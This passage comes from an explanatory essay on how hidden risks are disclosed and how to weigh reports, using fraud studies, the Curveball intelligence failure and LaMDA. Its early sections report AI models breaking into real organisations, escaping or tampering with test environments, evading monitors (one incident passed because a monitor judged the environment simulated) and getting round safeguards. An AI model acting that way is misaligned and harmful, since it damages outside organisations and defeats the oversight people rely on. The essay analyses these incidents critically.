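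A claim of "no known harm" depends on who has looked for harm. When Anthropic published its July account, it had contacted two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic hadn't searched its own records, both cases would have counted as "no known harm". Even that search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

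Anthropic's later statement is a better example of how to report finding nothing new. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Readers therefore know how many records the company examined, by what method, and that the method could detect the known cases, but not how many milder cases it found. Using a model to review other models also has a weakness. Anthropic discovered that some of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

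### Are the companies exaggerating?

Some observers suspect that companies disclose incidents as marketing. *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an article by the analyst firm Constellation Research, asks in its headline whether this was a "real worry or marketing". Even a question can influence readers. In a 1981 study by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people who read headlines that merely asked whether someone had done wrong thought worse of that person.

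The suspicion has a reasonable basis, because a warning about a powerful product also advertises it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic considered its Mythos model too skilled at finding software flaws for general release, and was giving access to a small group of major technology companies. That statement could make governments take the risk seriously, but it could also make other customers want the model. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented" and said it involved state-of-the-art hacking abilities, which admitted a failure but also praised its own model. Alarm could also help a large company win rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

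The details of a disclosure help show whether it is an advertisement. Anthropic wrote in July that Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and hadn't found any complex vulnerabilities. A company trying to show off its model's hacking skills would have little reason to emphasise that. The September account also contains unflattering facts that make poor marketing, including that pre-release tests had given no warning of the problem.

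Corrections can also show whether a company first exaggerated or understated a problem. Exaggerated claims should shrink when researchers examine them. Anthropic's account of these incidents became more serious under examination, so the July version erred towards reassurance. Outsiders can check specific claims about capability, but not a general remark that a model is frightening. Anthropic said in April that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the makers of that software can confirm or reject those findings.

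A sacrifice by a company is weaker evidence. OpenAI gave up some progress when it paused training in September, and a company that was only advertising probably wouldn't do that for long. But a pause can also calm regulators or give engineers time to fix an ordinary fault. Mother Jones is sceptical because AI companies warn of danger while supporting the Trump administration's push to expand AI and, in several cases, working for the military. This is a good reason to doubt how much they will sacrifice for safety, but it doesn't show that the incidents were invented or exaggerated.

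Employees can also exaggerate, either because they want regulation or because they read too much into a strange test result. A company may promote itself by exaggerating a real incident.

### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

The largest number in circulation came from unnamed sources. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, which she defined as cases where models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". These included getting round safeguards, creating message boards, escaping from test environments and trying to avoid monitors. The incidents included both successful and failed attempts, and happened both in tests and in real use. In some of the tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave.

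The number alone can't support the conclusion Mills drew from it, that the problem was orders of magnitude more complex than the public knew. Ten thousand repetitions of the same trick might need only one repair, while ten unrelated failures could be much harder to prevent.

She also compared the total with the 1.5 percent of test runs in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape. Her sources said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small rate could produce tens of thousands of incidents. The number of runs needed to produce 10,000 cases at that rate is

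10,000 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 667,000

Twenty thousand is about the smallest number most people would call "tens of thousands". At a rate of 1.5%, that many cases would require about 1.33 million runs, whereas 300,000 runs would produce only 4,500 cases. Tens of thousands of cases are therefore possible, but at this rate they would require more runs than "hundreds of thousands" suggests.

The calculation is also misleading because the two figures measure different things. The 1.5 percent comes from adversarial tests that required an escape, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. But it covers only one kind of misbehaviour by one company's model, while Mills's total covers many kinds and several models. These errors might partly cancel out, but nobody outside the companies can calculate by how much.

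Anthropic's own figures show how much depends on the choice of denominator, the total number of cases in which something could have gone wrong.

| What was counted | Number examined | Rate | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by Opus 5.5 to escape from or tamper with its test environment | Runs in two evaluations | 1 in 67 | Tasks that required an escape |
| Six runs in which models broke into real organisations (July search) | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 | Runs in which internet access was possible |
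| Seven runs in which models broke into real organisations (September search) | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million | Many kinds of tests, training and logs |

The last two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although they describe almost the same break-ins. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach a real company, so including them makes the rate look tiny. A company wanting to reassure people could quote the last rate, and a critic could quote 1.5 percent, without either stating a false number.

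A useful count of incidents needs a definition of a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident, but about 700 agents took part. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki, so a count of individual actions could pass 10,000 from that case alone. Anthropic counted Opus 4.7's four runs against the same company as one incident.

A count of incidents also needs a denominator, a severity scale and a description of the setting. Without a severity scale, a model that tries and fails to open a forbidden file counts as much as one that steals a company's data. The setting matters because misbehaviour that researchers provoke in a sealed test helps show a model's limits, while the same behaviour during routine work means the safeguards have already failed.

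Altman said OpenAI had been slow to disclose incidents partly because it had petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of agent logs to examine. That may explain why OpenAI had no final total in September, but it could still have published a provisional one. An informative report might read like this, though the numbers here are invented: "In 200,000 coding sessions by our staff in August, the model tried to disable a monitor 12 times and succeeded twice. We found no effect on anyone outside the company." Readers could compare those figures with September's, which they can't do with "tens of thousands".

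## How reliable each route is, and how to weigh a single report

A route can be unreliable because it misses most of the secrets it might expose, or because many of its reports are false. Misses are easiest to measure in corporate fraud, because shareholder lawsuits and news coverage leave much more detailed records than exist for secret weapons programmes or AI incidents.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

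In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits and dropped those that judges dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the fraud. The company itself revealed 64 of the frauds, and someone else exposed the other 152.

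| Who brought the fraud to light | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Journalists | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other public bodies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
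| The SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Customers and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

No route dominates. Employees rank first, with 17 percent of the 152 cases, but they account for only 12 percent of all 216. Journalists matter most in the largest frauds, probably because a bigger scandal does more for a reporter's career.

The counting rules affect these figures. Dyck and colleagues credited whoever started the exposure, so they attributed the Enron case to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee most people remember as the whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter who credited nobody, the case counts as the reporter's, so insiders probably contributed more than the table shows. Dyck and colleagues also inferred most of the short sellers' role, because in 17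 of the 22 cases the only sign of them was unusually heavy betting against the company before the news broke.

Rewards seem to bring more insiders forward. Under American law, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. Many such frauds involve health care, where employees exposed 41 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

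Exposing a fraud also affects careers differently depending on the job. Half of the auditors who exposed a client lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose clients someone else exposed. Within a year of breaking a fraud story, 18 percent of journalists had been promoted and none had been demoted, compared with 10 percent promoted and 12 percent demoted among comparable colleagues. This comparison included only 17 journalists, so the exact percentages mean little.

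### The frauds nobody finds

Enron's collapse in late 2001 destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old frauds, as did reporters and short sellers. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

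They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. In both groups they counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators found fraud at 6 percent of the former Andersen clients and 2 percent of the others. If the two groups had cheated equally often, and the extra scrutiny found everything, then ordinary scrutiny finds a third of all fraud:

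share normally found = rate found at other companies ÷ rate found at former Andersen clients = 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 33 percent

In the real data, the share was 29 percent for frauds that auditors helped to uncover, 34 percent for serious corrections to published accounts, 47 percent for securities fraud in general and 52 percent for cases that the SEC pursued. Dyck and colleagues prefer an estimate of 33 percent (95 percent confidence interval 24 to 45 percent), which pools the two measures that new auditors were most likely to affect.

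In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by 0.33 gives the main result, that about 10 percent of large companies commit securities fraud each year. Using the 47 percent figure for securities fraud instead gives about 7 percent.

The estimate that two-thirds of fraud normally stays hidden is too low if the scrutiny missed some frauds at Andersen's clients, and too high if those clients were more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues tested the second possibility with eight measures of fraud from before the collapse and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Andersen's clients and other companies also looked alike again in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded.

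### Is fraud a good guide to other secrets?

Fraud resembles a hidden danger at an AI developer in that employees often know about it first and the company has strong reasons to keep it quiet. But listed companies must have their accounts audited, and investors can make money by proving that those accounts are false. Few people outside an AI developer have an auditor's access or a short seller's incentives, so the share of its worst incidents that become public could easily be below a third.

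Rival intelligence services spend far more on finding state weapons programmes than anyone spends on investigating a single company, and a uranium plant is harder to hide than a false figure in a ledger. But an insider who talks may go to prison, and no court can order a foreign government to hand over its files.

The one-third figure therefore shouldn't be applied to these fields, though the experience with Andersen's clients is still relevant. A burst of scrutiny can reveal how much people had been missing, as Anthropic's search of its old test records did after the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from that search, because there was no comparable group of developers without the extra scrutiny.

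Neither fraud study measures how often an accusation is false, because Dyck and colleagues removed the weakest cases before counting. A reader with one alarming report therefore needs a different method to judge it.

### Honesty, access and interpretation

A source can be wrong because they lied, were never in a position to know, or misunderstood what they saw. Checking these possibilities separately helps, because an honest person with excellent access can still draw the wrong conclusion.

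Honesty is the hardest to judge from outside. Admitting what they don't know or mentioning facts that weaken their case is a good sign in a source. A motive to lie is a reason to check further, but it doesn't prove dishonesty. In health care, where employees could win millions of dollars by reporting fraud, Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of weak lawsuits than in other industries.

A source's access is easier to check, because their job, the dates they held it, the rooms they could enter and the files they could read limit what they could have seen.

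Readers need the observations behind an interpretation to judge it. For example, the flow rates Vanunu described helped researchers correct the published plutonium figure 35 years later.

### Turning a report into a probability

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the change in belief that a report should produce:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the source speaks. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the source would make this report if the claim were true, divided by the chance if it were false. The posterior odds are the odds after taking the report into account.

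Suppose a claim starts with a 5 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. If a source is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false, the odds become 0.053 × 4 ≈ 0.21, a probability of about 17 percent. The report more than triples the probability, but the claim is still probably false.

Three independent sources of the same quality multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability to about 77 percent. If two of the three are only repeating the third, there is just one source, and the probability stays at 17 percent. Reports that seem to confirm one another but come from the same source are called circular reporting.

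Most groups of sources are somewhere between independent witnesses and copies of one another. Colleagues may have seen different things but talked about them over lunch. Statisticians use a formula for the average of equally correlated measurements that can serve as a rough guide:

effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they all repeat the same thing. For 24 sources with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 24 ÷ 12.5, or about two. Adding more people barely helps, because at that correlation the effective number cannot exceed two. This matters for reports like Axios's of November 2026, which cited more than two dozen people from overlapping circles.

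The next table shows the probabilities for three starting points, again assuming that each source is four times as likely to speak if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Probability before any report | One source | 24 sources with a correlation of 0.5 | Three independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 13% | 39% |
| 5% | 17% | 43% | 77% |
| 20% | 50% | 78% | 94% |

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio or the correlation for real sources inside AI companies or weapons programmes, and the formula was not designed for testimony. The calculations are useful mainly because readers have to state their assumptions to do them. Someone who says a story "must be true" because 24 people confirmed it is assuming either that those people are largely independent or that the claim was already likely.

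The starting probability should come from similar cases where possible. For an accusation that a large listed company is committing fraud, the estimate of 10 percent is a reasonable start, and one source of the quality assumed here would raise it to about 31 percent. Few such figures exist for AI incidents, so two careful readers may start with very different probabilities. They can still agree on which new evidence would bring their estimates closer.

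### "Curveball" and the mobile laboratories

In November 1999 an Iraqi named Rafid Ahmed Alwan arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The BND passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which had sent nearly 100 reports from him to other American agencies by September 2001. His codename was Curveball.

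The agencies badly needed sources, because UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Curveball's reports led to increasingly alarming assessments. In December 2000 analysts wrote that credible reporting from a single source suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but that they couldn't confirm it. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. In October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Curveball was the main source for the claims about mobile laboratories throughout.

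President George W. Bush mentioned the laboratories in his State of the Union speech in January 2003. On 5 February Colin Powell, his secretary of state, described them to the UN Security Council. Powell cited an eyewitness and said other sources had corroborated the account. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the following month.

Investigators later found no mobile weapons laboratories and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of biological weapons in the early 1990s. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports as fabricated in May 2004. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

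### How one source came to look like many

The supposed corroboration came from three other people, who had each provided one report. One was an asylum seeker who took back his account in October 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. American intelligence officially labelled him a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The third described fermentation equipment on trucks and railway cars, and he too proved unreliable.

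Repetition also made the evidence look stronger. The Silberman-Robb Commission (2005), which Bush appointed to investigate the failure, criticised the short intelligence articles he received every morning. It found in *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq, that a steady run of articles on one subject gave the impression of fresh confirmation even when they all came from the same source. The commission also concluded that analysts gave Curveball's reports too much weight because the reports fitted what they already believed. Their beliefs had already raised the prior odds, so analysts who also treated the fit as proof of his honesty were counting those beliefs twice.

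Physical objects seemed to support Curveball's story too. Powell showed the Security Council drawings of the laboratories, which artists had based on intelligence reports. The Silberman-Robb report said that analysts had "replicated" the designs, but *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) quotes the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg, who concluded that nobody had built a working copy and that apparently only the drawings existed. After the invasion, soldiers found two trailers. When Curveball saw photographs of them, he said that parts resembled what he had described, and the CIA then cited the trailers as evidence of a hidden weapons programme. It was relying on Curveball to identify the objects that were supposed to confirm his story. The State Department's analysts soon objected, correctly, that the trailers weren't weapons laboratories.

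Bush cited the mobile laboratories in at least four speeches and statements before the war, according to the Los Angeles Times, and other world leaders repeated the claim. The exile group also offered its defector to journalists, and the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast his story about the laboratories in March 2002. A viewer who saw that interview and later heard Powell's speech might reasonably have thought that reporters and spies had found the same thing independently.

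Several other major intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, but this agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because allied services share reports. The American case on mobile laboratories, for example, began with a German source.

### The checks that officials missed

The Sunday Times questioned Vanunu for nearly five weeks before publishing, but the CIA didn't question Curveball until a year after the invasion. The BND refused to let the CIA meet him or read the original transcripts. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a collection of declassified documents, describes how his words, in English and Arabic, were translated into German and then back into English before American analysts read them. The only American who met him before the war, an official from the Defense Intelligence Agency, feared he might be an alcoholic and wasn't sure he was who he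 claimed to be.

A background check would have tested whether Curveball had the access he claimed. CBS reported in 2007 that he had been a poor student, not the brilliant engineer he claimed to be. German and American officials might have struggled to get records from Iraq before the war, but that was a reason to express less confidence in him. The Silberman-Robb Commission found that the Defense Intelligence Agency hadn't seriously tried to find out whether he was reliable.

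Some people inside the CIA had doubts. Tyler Drumheller, who ran its European operations, said a German official warned him about Curveball in the autumn of 2002 and that he passed the warning on. The German later said he had only warned that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify. Drumheller also claimed he warned George Tenet, the CIA's director, by telephone the night before Powell's speech. Tenet remembered the call but not the warning. Prados finds Tenet's denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Whichever account is right, the doubts never reached Powell, who had spent days trying to remove weak claims from his speech.

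The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. But the Los Angeles Times reported that the CIA punished employees who produced proof that Curveball had lied. Both could be true, because analysts may sincerely believe a claim while their managers punish those who question it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the mistakes could matter. Suppose that Iraq's past behaviour gave the mobile laboratories a 30 percent chance of existing. Four independent sources, each four times likelier to speak if the claim was true, would raise this to 99 percent, which would justify "high confidence". But a known fabricator should have a likelihood ratio of 1, which means that his report changes nothing. If the other two minor sources also add nothing, and Curveball, unvetted, has a ratio of only 1.5, the probability is

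(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 1.5 ≈ 0.64, or 39 percent

An honest summary based on those numbers would have said that the laboratories might exist but probably didn't.

### Evidence that fits either way

The same estimate relied on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most American agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, which analysts treated as a cover story. But Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so its answer had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and supported neither side. The tubes' dimensions were far more informative, because they exactly matched those of tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, as one would expect if Iraq was telling the truth.

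A search that finds nothing is also easy to misread. Inspectors will find nothing if a country has no weapons, but they may also find nothing if it hides them very well. Good concealment can therefore make an empty search almost worthless as evidence that the weapons don't exist, but it can't make the search evidence that they do. The Silberman-Robb Commission found that some analysts had made this mistake, treating contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding its programmes.

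The tubes case is also an example of circular reporting through the press. On 8 September 2002 The New York Times reported, citing unnamed American officials, that Iraq had sought tubes for enriching uranium. Vice-President Dick Cheney referred to the article on television the same day, so viewers heard the government's claim supported by a newspaper that had got it from the government.

A simple check is sometimes enough to discredit a report. Three foreign intelligence reports said that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger, and all three were based on forged documents. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The US embassy in Rome received copies of the documents in October 2002, but the CIA still hadn't checked whether they were genuine when Bush told Congress in January 2003 that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The IAEA recognised the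 forgeries as soon as it examined them.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer whose honesty few people doubted. In the autumn of 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased Google language model, for hateful or discriminatory language. During long conversations it produced claims that it had feelings and feared being switched off. He became convinced that it was sentient, meaning capable of feeling, and reported this inside Google, which reviewed his evidence and rejected his conclusion. In June 2022 he took his claim to the Washington Post and published an edited transcript. Google dismissed him the following month for breaking its confidentiality rules.

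Lemoine also had excellent access, since he had used the model himself. There is little reason to doubt that LaMDA produced the sentences he reported, but most experts who commented thought he had misinterpreted them.

The transcript shows why. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. It agreed. LaMDA had learned from human writing, in which people often describe their feelings, and its training rewarded replies that suited the conversation. A model without feelings would probably give the same answer, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. When a Washington Post reporter asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine replied that she had never treated it like one. If that explains the different answer, LaMDA was changing its answers to suit the questioner, which makes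 its statements about itself weak evidence.

Like the physicists who examined Vanunu's account, these experts were mostly judging the same material, so their judgments were far from independent. Because there is no accepted test for sentience, they could show that Lemoine's evidence was weak but couldn't prove him wrong. Google also had an obvious interest in rejecting the claim. But Lemoine had published the conversations, so readers didn't have to rely on either side's description of them.

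More questioning might have exposed Curveball's lies, but Lemoine could have answered every question truthfully and still been mistaken. When an insider at an AI company is sincere, the most useful check is to give the original records to people who don't share the insider's interpretation and ask what else could have produced the records.

### The routes compared

The table scores each route on the four measures of a disclosure. "Data" marks a score based on a count of many cases, sometimes from another field, and "cases" marks one based on a few individual examples, such as the slow disclosures by AI developers in 2026. All the accuracy scores are marked "cases". Measuring an error rate would require counting the false reports from each route, which neither of the fraud studies did.

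| Route | Lag | Accuracy | Completeness | Cost to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider reports to a manager or authority | Long, and many never become public (cases) | High for things seen, medium for interpretation (cases) | Low, since one person sees only part (cases) | High for employees who are named (data on fraud) |
| Journalist working with an insider | Medium, often weeks of checking (cases) | Medium, higher with documents (cases) | Medium (cases) | High for the insider (cases), low for the reporter (data on fraud) |
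| Rival government | Long, from months to decades (cases) | Mixed: right about Fordow, wrong about Iraq (cases) | Low, to protect intelligence methods (cases) | High if publication exposes an agent or a method (cases) |
| Leak by an official | Varies widely (cases) | Mixed (cases) | Low, since the official chooses what to reveal (cases) | Low for most, severe for the few who face charges (data) |
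| Company's report to a regulator | Days if the regulator publishes it, a year or more if not (cases) | High, though early notices need correcting (cases) | Medium for serious harm (cases), low for near misses (data on hospitals) | Low where the law offers immunity (cases) |
| Outside measurement | From hours to many years (cases) | High for the trace, medium for its cause (cases) | Low (cases) | Usually low, but evaluators can lose access (cases) |
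| Holder's own announcement | From days to months (cases) | High for events, medium for causes (cases) | Low, since the holder selects the facts (cases) | Medium, mainly damage to reputation and new investigations (cases) |
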